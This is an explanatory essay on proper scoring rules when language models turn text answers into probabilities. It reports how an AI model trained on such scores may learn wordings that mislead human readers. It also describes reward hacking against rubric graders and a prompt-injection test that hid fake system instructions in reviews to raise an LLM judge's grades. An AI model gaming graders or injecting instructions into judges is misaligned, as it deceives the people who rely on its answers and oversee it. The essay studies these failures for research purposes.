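# Rewarding honest answers when a model turns them into probabilities

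## How scoring rules reward honest reports, and what changes when the report is text

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability against what then happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists to pay the subjects of experiments, and engineers to train machine-learning models. Suppose a town council asks an adviser whether a new bridge will open by the end of June, and she puts the chance at 0.7. Under a *proper scoring rule*, she expects her highest score if she states the probability she believes, which is 0.7. If she instead writes "The bridge will probably open by the end of June", someone or something has to turn that sentence into a number before the rule can be applied.

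### When the report is a number

We start with the numerical case, where the *outcome*, y, is 1 if the bridge opens by the end of June and 0 if it does not. The two outcomes and their probabilities form a small *probability space*. The adviser's *belief*, p, is the probability she actually assigns to the claim. Her *report*, r, is the probability she states, which need not equal p. A scoring rule S(r, y), fixed before she answers, determines her score for each combination of report and outcome.

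She does not know y when she answers, so she can only compare reports by the score she expects from them:

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

The rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than r = p, whatever her belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for forecasts over any set of outcomes.

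Many natural-looking payments fail this test. Suppose the council pays the adviser r if the bridge opens and 1 − r if it does not. If she believes the probability of opening is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so she does best by claiming certainty. Suppose instead that the council pays 1 if the outcome she called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. Every report above 0.5 then has an expected payment of 0.7, so she does as well by reporting 0.51 or 1 as by reporting 0.7. This payment, called the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper, and it would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to know how sure she is.

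The best-known strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In the form where higher is better, it is

S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

The lecture slides *07 Beliefs* find the best report by setting a derivative to zero. Completing the square takes no longer and also gives the cost of a dishonest report. The expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]
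= 1 − p + 2pr − r²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on what the adviser believes, and she cannot change it by choosing her words. The last term is a penalty equal to the squared distance between belief and report. It vanishes at r = p and nowhere else. For her belief of 0.7 the numbers are these:

| Report r | Score if the bridge opens | Score if it does not | Expected score at p = 0.7 |
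|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The exaggerated report of 0.9 scores better than the honest one whenever the bridge opens, which by the adviser's own estimate happens seven times in ten. The honest report scores better only on average, and one bridge cannot show whether she was honest. Her average score also changes very little near the honest report. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 worsens it by 0.0025, so a small advantage from some other source could outweigh the loss from a small distortion.

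The *logarithmic score*, the other standard choice, is ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. It is also strictly proper. At a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have expected scores of about −0.69, −0.61 and −0.76. Unlike the Brier score, it penalizes her nearly twice as much for overstating by 0.2 as for understating by 0.2. A report of 1 on a claim that turns out false scores minus infinity, so anyone who applies the score to text has to decide what probability a flat "it will open" counts as.

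Proper rules share a geometry, which the Brier score illustrates. If an adviser reports her true belief p, her expected score is 1 − p(1 − p), a curve that falls from 1 at either end to 0.75 in the middle. If she reports 0.7 whatever her belief, her expected score is a straight line, rising from 0.51 at p = 0 to 0.91 at p = 1. The line touches the curve at 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else. Every other fixed report also gives a line that touches the curve only where report and belief match, so an adviser who misreports her belief lowers her expected score. According to a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy and Savage, every proper rule for a finite set of outcomes (apart from some irregular cases) comes from a convex curve in this way, and a strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule.

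Convexity also rewards the adviser for gathering information. Suppose she can call the site engineer before she answers, and expects the call to move her belief to 0.9 with probability 0.6 and to 0.4 with probability 0.4. Her average belief is still 0.7, but her expected Brier score, if she reports honestly after the call, rises from 0.79 to 0.85. She will make the call if the extra 0.06 is worth the trouble to her.

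The computer scientist John McCarthy had this problem in mind in 1956. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the actual weather. The client wants the weatherman to state his real probabilities, and then to run the experiments the client would have run. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the theory for personal probabilities in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory from McCarthy's result for finite sets of outcomes to the complete characterization of proper scoring rules that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007.

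The proof assumes that the adviser wants only the highest expected score, a condition that *07 Beliefs* states as risk neutrality. Savage knew that real experts would not always meet this condition. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes his practical remarks at length. Savage wrote that large payments make an expert think harder but also tempt her to report numbers that reflect her attitude to risk. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough. He also saw that acting on advice can make it impossible to check. If a company drills only where its geologist is hopeful, nobody learns whether the geologist was right about the other sites. Similarly, if the council halts the bridge because the adviser sounded doubtful, nobody learns whether the doubt was justified.

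A proper score can also be made improper by accident. Adding a constant or multiplying by a fixed positive number keeps it proper. But forecasters often convert scores into "skill scores", which measure improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

### When the report is a sentence

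Savage wanted experts to give up vague words. One of his subsections, which Sono reproduces, is titled "Yes, No, or Maybe is not enough". Scoring text instead lets the adviser answer in a sentence, which a language model turns into probabilities for the rule to score. This can be useful because a written answer can hold several claims, along with their reasons and conditions, and because most people (and most AI systems, most of the time) already answer in ordinary language.

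We call whoever gives the answer the *answering model*, whether it is an AI system or a person like the adviser. The *scoring model* is the language model that turns the answer into probabilities, a score or both. It is necessary because S(r, y) accepts only numbers, and the adviser's sentence contains no probability. The sentence also doesn't list the claims on which the council should judge her. Getting from the sentence to a score takes five steps.

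1. **Choose the claims.** The scoring side draws up a *claim list*, say that the bridge opens by the end of June and that it stays within budget, and the four combinations of true and false become the outcomes in the probability space.
2. **Read the words.** For each claim that the answer addresses, the scoring model produces a *reading*, the probability it takes the answer to state, so that "probably" might become 0.7.
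3. **Fill in silence.** The adviser did not mention the budget, so the scoring model has to supply a number, commonly its *prior*, b, the probability it gave the claim before reading the answer.
4. **Settle the truth.** The scoring side gives each claim a *label*, true or false, and may have to decide whether a single open lane on 30 June makes an open bridge.
5. **Apply the rule.** The Brier or logarithmic formula turns each reading and label into a score, and an average over the claim list gives the total.

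The mathematics of the previous pages applies only to step 5. In those pages, r was a number the adviser chose. Now she chooses words, and r is the probability that the scoring model extracts from them. Her expected Brier score on the bridge claim is still 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)², which is still highest when the scoring model extracts 0.7 from her answer. The proof does not guarantee that the council would also understand that answer as 0.7.

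Suppose the scoring model converts "will probably open" to 0.9 and "might well open" to 0.7. The first sentence has an expected score of 0.75 and the second 0.79. An adviser who has learned this will write "might well open", even if everyone on the council takes those words to mean an even chance. The rule is still strictly proper, yet it rewards her for leaving her audience with the wrong belief. This can happen without any intent to mislead. If the answering model is an AI system trained on the score, the training can favor the higher-scoring wording.

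The other steps can shift the best answer too. If the adviser expects the scoring side to count a bridge with a single open lane as open, she may put the chance of a "true" label at 0.8 while believing the chance that the bridge is open in the ordinary sense is 0.7. Her score depends on the label, so her expected score is highest when her report is read as 0.8. And if the claim list leaves out the budget, she can write anything about it without affecting her score.

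*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) presents an early method for scoring text against an expert's text. It proves that honest answers do best when the language model makes no mistakes in its part of the work, and warns that mistakes may break properness. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on that method and gives the example of a student who reviews a classmate's proof and writes that one step is "likely correct", which the paper takes to mean a probability of 70%. That reading seems sensible, but nothing in the Brier formula supports 70% over 60% or 85%. Support would have to come from evidence about what the student meant or what readers understand.

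### Asking a model for a grade instead

A *direct judge* skips the steps. The council gives a language model the adviser's answer, perhaps with an expert's answer for comparison, and asks for a grade. This is much easier to set up, but the proof of properness cannot apply because the grade does not come from a stated probability, a label and a known formula. Lu and colleagues point out that this kind of grading lacks provable guarantees such as truthfulness.

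Without that guarantee, people can raise a report's score without adding relevant information. Wu and Hartline asked GPT-4 to grade students' reviews of homework by comparing them with the instructor's reviews. They then added to each student's review a one-paragraph request for a slightly higher grade, disguised as a system instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grade rose by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 in three classes, although the prompt had warned that reviews might contain such tricks. Newer judges have a related weakness. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested four language models as direct judges on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They applied *manipulations*, changes meant to raise the score without adding relevant information, such as appending empty filler sentences or restating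 every claim in its strongest form. Depending on the judge, the average score rose significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.

Restating claims in their strongest form is the change that matters most for the adviser. Under the Brier score, raising the reading from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers her expected score by 0.04. With a direct judge, no one can predict whether the same change will lower or raise her grade.

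The more robust metrics in Xu and colleagues' study estimate how much information an answer shares with a reference text. Xu and colleagues describe proper scoring rules as separate from these metrics, and do not show that a proper score would have passed their tests. Their results are evidence against relying on direct judges, but provide little evidence about how well the five steps hold up when someone attacks the reading itself.

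Direct judges also have an advantage over proper scores, because their grades often match human grades more closely. In Wu and Hartline's two undergraduate classes, the rank correlation between the direct judge's grades and the instructor's was 0.84 and 0.73, compared with 0.65 in both classes for the most consistent of their proper scores. In the graduate class, the direct judge did worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.63. Some of the direct judge's advantage may come from the choice of proper rule. When Lu and colleagues searched among proper rules for the one closest to instructors' grades, the correlation for individual reviews reached 0.72, compared with 0.29 for a simple average of the kind Wu and Hartline had tested.

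## Deciding whose understanding an honest answer must match

The score rewards the adviser for words that lead the scoring model to her belief, even if the council, which will read the answer and plan around it, understands those words differently.

### The best-scoring text has the closest reading

Suppose the council fixes the scoring model and a strictly proper rule before the adviser writes, and her words do not affect the label. Let r(t) be the reading that the scoring model produces from a text t. The adviser's choice of text can change her expected score only by changing r(t), so two texts with the same reading have the same expected score, even if people understand them very differently.

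Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting her belief p as a number, which for the Brier score is the curve 1 − p(1 − p). Her expected score for a text is

G(p) − D(p, r(t))

where D is the vertical gap, at p, between the curve and the straight line that touches it at r(t). Mathematicians call this gap a *Bregman divergence*. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it as the expected reward that an expert loses by reporting one probability while believing another. Under a strictly proper rule, D is zero when r(t) = p and positive otherwise, so her best text is the one with the smallest D, the one whose reading lies closest to her belief. What the words mean to anybody else does not appear in the formula.

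The result holds only if the scoring rule is strictly proper. Under the zero-one score, which isn't strictly proper, an adviser who thinks the bridge is more likely than not to open on time would expect the same score from any wording that the scoring model converts to a probability above 0.5.

In a made-up example of this result, the scoring model's dictionary contains three wordings, and the adviser believes with probability 0.7 that the bridge will open on time.

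| Wording | Scoring model's reading | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.154 |
| "perhaps" | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "an even chance" | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.082 |

She should write "perhaps" under either rule. But a council member who reads "perhaps" as 0.4 will think the bridge is more likely to be late than on time. If he reads "probably" as 0.7, the adviser could have told him exactly what she believes by writing that instead, at an expected loss to herself of 0.04.

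*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the divergence as the amount an expert expects to lose by lying. This description is correct when the expert reports a number. When the report is text, the adviser can lose 0.04 for using plain English, yet lose nothing for misleading the council.

### When no available wording fits the belief

The adviser may not have a wording for every belief. The scoring model may return only a few values, or the council may ask for a one-word answer. She then has to choose the wording whose reading is nearest to her belief, and which reading is nearest can depend on the proper scoring rule.

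Suppose her belief is 0.96 and the only readings she can reach are 0.9 and 1.0. Under the Brier score, the lower reading adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to her expected penalty and the higher one adds 0.04² = 0.0016, so she should write the sentence that the scoring model reads as certain. Under the logarithmic score, her expected score is −0.193 for the lower reading and minus infinity for the higher one, because she sees a 4% chance that the bridge will be late. She should therefore choose the wording read as 0.9. Capping the highest reading may not remove the disagreement between the two scores. With a cap of 0.99, the expected logarithmic score is still better for 0.9, by less than 0.001, but with a cap of 0.98 it is better for the stronger wording.

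Both rules are strictly proper, and neither is wrong. According to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), every proper rule has its own divergence, and almost any decision problem generates a proper rule. For example, suppose the council can book an opening ceremony that gains 1 − c if the bridge opens on time and loses c if it does not. Booking is worthwhile if the chance of opening on time exceeds c. If the council acts on a reading of r when the adviser's belief is p, it makes the wrong choice only when c lies between r and p, and its expected loss is then the distance between p and c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, this loss is half the Brier penalty. Weighting each threshold by 1/[c(1 − c)] in the same calculation gives the logarithmic penalty, so a decision with a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5.

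So the choice of rule matters most for claims that are nearly certain, and little in the middle of the scale. With the invented dictionary, the adviser should switch from "perhaps" to "probably" at a belief of 0.80 under the Brier score and 0.81 under the logarithmic score. If the council knows which decisions will depend on the answers, it has a reason to prefer one rule. But changing the rule will not bring the scoring model's dictionary closer to what the words mean in English.

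### Three standards of honesty

People who call an answer honest may be using any of three standards. Under the *ordinary-meaning standard*, an answer is honest if its normal meaning matches the adviser's belief. Under the *scoring-model standard*, it is honest if the scoring model recovers her belief from it. Under the *user standard*, it is honest if the person who will eventually rely on it understands her belief from it.

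Each standard can require a different wording. Suppose the eventual user is a mayor who has heard too many optimistic forecasts and discounts whatever his advisers tell him. The numbers are again invented.

| Wording | Ordinary meaning | Scoring model's reading | Mayor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| "probably" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "perhaps" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

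An adviser with a belief of 0.7 should write "probably" to match ordinary meaning, "perhaps" to satisfy the scoring model and "almost certainly" to inform the mayor. The three standards agree on a wording when all three columns hold the same number. They agree on every wording only if the scoring model and the user both assign the same probabilities to wordings as ordinary speakers do. A proper rule guarantees only the scoring-model standard, so showing that an answer meets the other two requires evidence about how people interpret it.

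Philosophers and economists have studied the difference between a statement's ordinary meaning and its effect on the listener in their work on lying and deception. The traditional definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) analyzes, has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception more sharply. In his model, a message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the sender knows to be true, however the listener interprets it. It is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have given the listener more accurate beliefs. A lie therefore need not deceive, as when a seller makes inflated claims and every buyer discounts them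 correctly.

Sobel's sender knows the truth, while the adviser has only a probability, but the comparison with other available messages still applies. If a council member hears "perhaps" as 0.4 and "probably" as 0.7, then "perhaps" leaves him further from her belief than "probably" would have. Saying "perhaps" is still hard to call a lie, because it arguably commits her only to the possibility that the bridge will open. Telling the distrustful mayor "almost certainly" overstates her belief but informs him correctly. The encyclopedia entry discusses a similar case, the "altruistic lie", in which a speaker makes an untruthful statement to a distrustful hearer in order to give him a true belief. The traditional definition does not count this as a lie.

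True but misleading answers are also a problem for scoring, because whether the score penalizes them depends on whether the scoring model draws the inferences a listener would. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health the day before, but knows that he has since been killed. The doctor would be lying if she answered "He's fine", but only misleading if she answered that she saw him yesterday and he was fine, and she could later deny having claimed that he was alive. A scoring model that uses only the literal content of the misleading answer will find nothing in it about the son's present condition. If the model instead makes the dying woman's inference, it will convert the answer into a high probability that he is well, and a proper scoring rule will penalize it heavily.

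Ordinary meaning depends on more than literal content. Viebahn argues that speakers can lie with figures of speech, as when a host who knows the food has run out says there are tons of it left. He distinguishes lying from misleading by what speakers commit themselves to. A council that adopts the ordinary-meaning standard would therefore need to decide how its scoring model should treat exaggeration and irony.

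The adviser may be dishonest with the council even if she writes only for the scoring model. Under the traditional definition, nobody can lie to a listener who merely overhears, or to something the speaker takes to be a machine. But the encyclopedia entry allows for lies that reach people through machines, such as false answers to a cash machine's questions. The adviser is in much the same position if her answer goes on to the council after scoring.

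### Whether the scoring model's dialect is simply another language

A defender of the invented dictionary could object that words have no meaning apart from how people use them. If the answering model writes "perhaps" when its belief is 0.7 and the scoring model reads it as 0.7, the answer has conveyed the belief correctly. On this view, "perhaps" means 0.7 in the models' shared language, and the answer is no more misleading than a German poison label with the word "Gift", which is German for "poison".

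The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory behind this objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*. A language pairs sentences with meanings. A population speaks it when its members are truthful and trusting in it: they say a sentence only if they believe what it means, and they believe the sentences they hear. Each member has reason to go along because the others do. The pairing is arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

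Game theory makes the objection more precise. In a *cheap-talk game*, a sender who knows something sends a message that doesn't itself affect either player's payoff, and a receiver responds. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed a version in which the two have partly different interests, so the sender reveals only a range containing the truth. Sobel's later paper shows that swapping the messages, along with the receiver's responses to them, turns one equilibrium into another. So for any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game that conveys information, there is another that conveys the same information but in which the sender lies, by the accepted meanings of the words. In the Crawford–Sobel game, there is also an equilibrium that conveys the same information and in which the sender tells the truth.

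The same argument applies to scoring. If we swapped "probably" and "perhaps" in both the scoring model's dictionary and all the adviser's answers, every score would stay the same. So no number of scores can show whether the adviser and the scoring model use words as English speakers do. This seems to be the most useful part of the objection, because it means that high scores are not evidence that people will understand the answers.

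The objection does not show that the council has understood anything. On Lewis's account, a convention holds within a population when nearly everyone in it conforms, expects the others to conform, and knows that this is common knowledge. The council members do not conform to the scoring model's dictionary and may not know it exists. We can grant that the dialect is a language, but the council does not speak it. Having only two speakers is a weak reason to deny that it is a language, since *Convention for One* (2026) argues that even a single person can have conventions, which coordinate her past and future selves. Readers are also unlikely to look up "perhaps" as they would an unknown foreign word, because they think they already understand it.

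This reply also doesn't depend on Lewis being right about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson deny that convention explains language at all, but the council would misread "perhaps" even if they are right.

The problem remains even when both sides want the same outcome. In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2009) study senders and receivers who share a goal but are unsure how well the other commands their common language. In one example, the sender observes a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver tries to guess it. The sender always has one message available, which might be silence. Suppose that half the time she also has a second, which she uses for high numbers. When the receiver gets the first message, he cannot tell whether the number is low or the sender had nothing else to say. In equilibrium he guesses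 about 0.43, a compromise between the 0.31 he would have guessed had he known she had both messages and the 0.5 he would have guessed had he known she had only one.

A council member who knows about the dialect, but not whether a particular answer uses it, is in a similar position. If he thinks "perhaps" is equally likely to mean 0.7 or 0.4, he will settle on 0.55, which is wrong in either case. The council could publish the scoring model's dictionary alongside the answers. Readers who consulted it could then work out the adviser's belief, just as buyers discount a seller's inflated claims. They would not need the endless layers of mutual knowledge in Lewis's definition. Blume and Board (2013) find in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language* that doubts about what others know about one's language do almost no harm on average when interests coincide. But written answers are often passed on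 without their footnotes, and a published dictionary does not help readers who never see it.

### What the answering model must know about its reader

To meet the scoring-model standard, an answering model needs to know which of its possible texts the scoring model will read as closest to its belief. To meet the user standard, it needs the same knowledge about people it may never encounter, and they will not all read alike. Suppose users' readings of a wording have mean m and variance v. The expected squared gap between the answering model's belief and a user's reading is

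(p − m)² + v

If a model's belief is 0.7, a word that users read as 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, gives an expected squared gap of 0.0225 between the belief and a user's reading. A phrase that they read as 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives a gap of only 0.005. Agreement among readers can therefore matter more than an accurate average. This favors writing "about 70%", which could satisfy all three standards if the scoring model and the users take the number at face value.

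An answering model can come to write in the scoring model's dialect even if nothing in the training process represents the dictionary, the council or an aim to mislead anyone. Suppose that, on claims where its belief is 0.7, it starts by writing "probably" half the time and "perhaps" the other half. "Probably" scores higher whenever a claim turns out true, which is most of the time, but "perhaps" scores 0.04 higher on average. If one scored both wordings on the same claims, this lead would reach twice its standard error after about 84 claims, which is very few for machine learning. Training raises the probability of texts that score above average, so it can shift the answering model toward "perhaps".

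The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* considers a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. The predator's ancestors caught more prey when they happened to flash the right pattern, and no predator had to understand why. The essay also discusses whether the signal is still deceptive once the prey have learned to discount it. By then the signal gives them less information, even when a real mate sends it. Similarly, users who learn to distrust "perhaps" would also discount it when someone uses it in the ordinary way.

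The traditional definition of lying is awkward to apply to trained systems because it depends on intention. Sobel's formal test for deception uses only the beliefs that the available messages would produce in the listener, and an auditor can measure those by asking people what they understood. Sobel does, however, describe deception as deliberate and give his sender a model of the listener.

### Whether language models have beliefs to report

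The training argument doesn't require the answering model to have beliefs. Among cases that the model treats alike, the wording that scores best is the one read as the probability closest to the share of claims labeled true. But the three standards of honesty do require beliefs, because each compares an answer with what the answering model believes. One can ask a language model for a probability, but the number it gives might have little to do with how it behaves.

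In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four medical tasks. The tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, assessing children with a fever, and assessing babies who would not stop crying. The researchers tested GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate one, with the same evidence, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separate conversations prevented the stated probability from influencing the decision.

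The paper's main test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. Suppose the adviser puts two bridges at 0.7 but advises the council to postpone only one of the ceremonies, and the bridges she singles out this way tend to be late. Her advice then contains information that her stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though by widely varying amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by an average of about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two GPT-5 settings, and 15% for Llama. For DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal effort, the uncertainty around these averages included zero. In four of the 16 combinations, knowing the decision did not improve the prediction, although the formal test still found a dependence.

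A second test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker form of the condition, and Llama violated it on the fever task. Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, the penalty behind the Brier score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the stated probabilities about as much as asking the same question again. Llama's answers changed considerably more.

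These results suggest that the stronger models' stated probabilities are usable but incomplete summaries of whatever guides their decisions. The results cannot establish sincerity, because a model that deliberately misreported its belief and acted in line with the false report could pass both tests.

Newer models may do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 differently worded questions about each case. The cases involved kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tried to explain all of a model's responses to a case with a single inferred number, its degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. In the best of them, a directly stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. Weaker models changed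 their decisions when the same choice was presented in a different form, and were often more reluctant to act when it was presented as a bet.

The study also gives reason to doubt that a model has one belief per question. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if an answering model reasons before it writes, the p in the formulas should be its belief at the end of that reasoning, which may differ from a probability elicited in a fresh conversation.

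In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 datasets. The models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when the question mentioned payoffs, even though the evidence was the same. A score is also a payoff, so telling a small model how its answer will be scored might change the belief that the score is supposed to elicit. Training made the models substantially more coherent. Because each training example paired a model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it, the models learned to act on their beliefs, but those beliefs did not become more accurate.

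## Choosing the claims to score and what silence counts as

Before applying any formula, the scorer has to decide which claims to score and what probability to enter for a claim that the answer doesn't mention. Both decisions can change which answer scores best. For example, if the bridge's budget is not on the claim list, the answering model gets no credit for honestly stating a firm belief about it, even in words that everyone understands alike.

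### From a pile of reviews to a claim list

Wu and Hartline built their method for peer grading, where students review one another's homework and an instructor reviews it too. The method compares the students' reviews with the instructor's, which serve as *reference answers*. It has five steps for each assignment.

1. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews into a list of short claims, such as "the base case is correct" for a proof by induction.
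2. For each piece of homework, the model marks whether the instructor's review agrees with each claim, disagrees with it or does not mention it. These marks supply the labels.
3. The share of the homework for which a claim holds becomes its prior. If the instructor found the base case correct in six of eight proofs, b is 0.75.
4. The model marks a student's review in the same way. "Agree" gives a reading of 1, "disagree" a reading of 0, and "not mentioned" a reading of b.
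5. A proper scoring rule compares each reading with its label, and the student's score combines the results, for instance by averaging them.

Students cannot influence the list, because it comes from the instructor's reviews. Lu and colleagues use the same method with a more elaborate first step. Their model splits compound remarks such as "part A is correct and part B is wrong". It then writes an opposite for every remark and groups the results into 10 to 12 claims, so that praise and criticism of the same thing end up in one claim.

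Wu and Hartline tested the method by averaging each student's scores over all the reviews the student wrote in a class and comparing the resulting ranking of students with the instructor's. The correlation mentioned earlier, 0.65 in both undergraduate classes, was with GPT-4 doing the language work. When they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell to 0.18 in one class and 0.11 in the other. The reviews, the instructor's grades and the scoring rule were the same, so the drop came entirely from the language model's part of the work, and checking only that the rule was proper would not have revealed it.

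Ranking students by their averages also makes the score look more precise than it is for a single answer, because errors in individual reviews partly cancel. Lu and colleagues used newer Gemini 2.5 models to compare scores review by review, on 276 reviews by 23 students in one algorithms class and 240 by 24 students in another. The much lower correlation for a simple average, 0.29, comes from this comparison. The council has one answer about one bridge, so its situation is closer to the review-by-review comparison.

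### What the list leaves out

If the council's list of claims to score contains only the opening date, an adviser who thinks there is an even chance of staying within budget loses nothing by writing "comfortably within budget".

Lu and colleagues state that errors in the summarizing step do not affect truthfulness. They argue that even if the model lists the wrong points, the score remains proper as long as the model correctly reads what the texts imply about those points. This is right for the claims on the list, because even an odd claim has a label, and the adviser does best if the scoring model's reading of her answer matches her belief about that claim.

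For everything else in the answer, the statement is true only because a proper rule allows ties. No answer can beat the honest one, but any number of dishonest answers can score just as well. Lu and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they call a score that gives every review the same mark "weakly truthful". A list of only irrelevant claims would be truthful in the same weak sense. When honest and dishonest answers tie, a mayor who slightly prefers good news, or AI training that slightly rewards cheerful answers, is enough to make "comfortably within budget" the better choice for the adviser.

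This way of making the list misses some useful opinions. Lu and colleagues instruct their model to form a new group only when at least two opinions fit it, and to ignore any lone opinion that it cannot group. A careful reviewer should catch an unusual error in one student's proof, but earns nothing for finding it unless it also bears on a broader claim such as "part A is correct".

Merging claims loses information in a different way. Suppose the list contains the single claim that the bridge will open by the end of June and stay within budget. The adviser gives the opening date a probability of 0.7, the budget 0.5 and the combination 0.4. The score can elicit only the 0.4. Another adviser might be certain that the bridge will stay within budget and give the opening date 0.4. Both would score best with answers that the model reads as 0.4. From that number alone, the council can't tell whether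 it should look for money, as the first adviser's beliefs suggest, or move the ceremony, as the second's do.

Scoring the two claims separately would elicit the 0.7 and the 0.5, but the probability that both come true could still be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. If the council cares whether both come true, it has to list that as a separate claim.

Scoring a merged claim may not even elicit a belief about the whole claim, because language models often accept a claim when only half of it is met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that mark answers against a *rubric*, or list of criteria. It collected 53,447 cases in which the marking model credited a criterion that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36.0% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A scoring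 model that made the same mistake would count "The bridge will open in June" as a yes to the merged claim, although the adviser has not mentioned the budget.

Training on rubrics that cover mainly what an answer should contain can also raise a model's scores while making its answers worse. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required a check for errors or ruled something out carried 8.6%. They trained a medical model on such rubrics, using a fairly accurate marking model. Judge models that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics, judges from the same three model families preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. *Scoring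 Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar split, in which scores on the listed criteria rose but scores on physician-written criteria not used in training fell below the untrained model's.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) shows how a small gap in a list of criteria can leave an error unpenalized. In a medical coding task, an answer gave a code for the external cause of an injury as the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. It still met all four criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear. In another case, all three rubric criteria restated one side of a contested clinical question, and an answer that used the diagnostic criteria to argue for the other side scored zero.

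### Claims that are on the list but hardly count

The score fitted by Lu and colleagues also has blind spots. Each claim has six possible results, because the student can be read as saying yes, no or nothing, and the label can be true or false. Lu and colleagues search for the six values that bring the total closest to the instructor's grades while keeping the rule proper, rather than taking them from a standard formula. On grades out of 10, the mean squared error was 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same grade.

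These figures, like the correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier, may make the score look better than it is. With 10 to 12 claims, the search adjusts 60 to 72 numbers for each assignment, and each assignment has on average about 23 reviews. Requiring the rule to be proper removes some of this freedom. But Lu and colleagues don't describe a test on reviews left out of the fitting, so the score may match grades on new reviews much less well.

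In the assignment the paper presents in detail, the fitted score for claims such as "part A details are clear" and "submission well-structured" depended almost entirely on the label rather than on what the student reported. Claims about correctness counted for more. If the budget claim had a weight of 0.01 in the council's score, overstating a belief by 0.2 would lower the adviser's expected score by 0.0004.

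A low weight is reasonable if the council does not care about a claim. But the fitting procedure learns which claims predicted past grades, and these may not match the claims the council cares about. Suppose the list includes a claim about cracked bearings, but no bridge in the council's records ever had any. Every past adviser said the bearings were sound, and every past label matched. The claim then explains none of the differences between grades, so nothing in the data leads the fit to reward honesty about it, even though cracked bearings may be the most important thing an adviser could report.

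### Letting the answer supply the list

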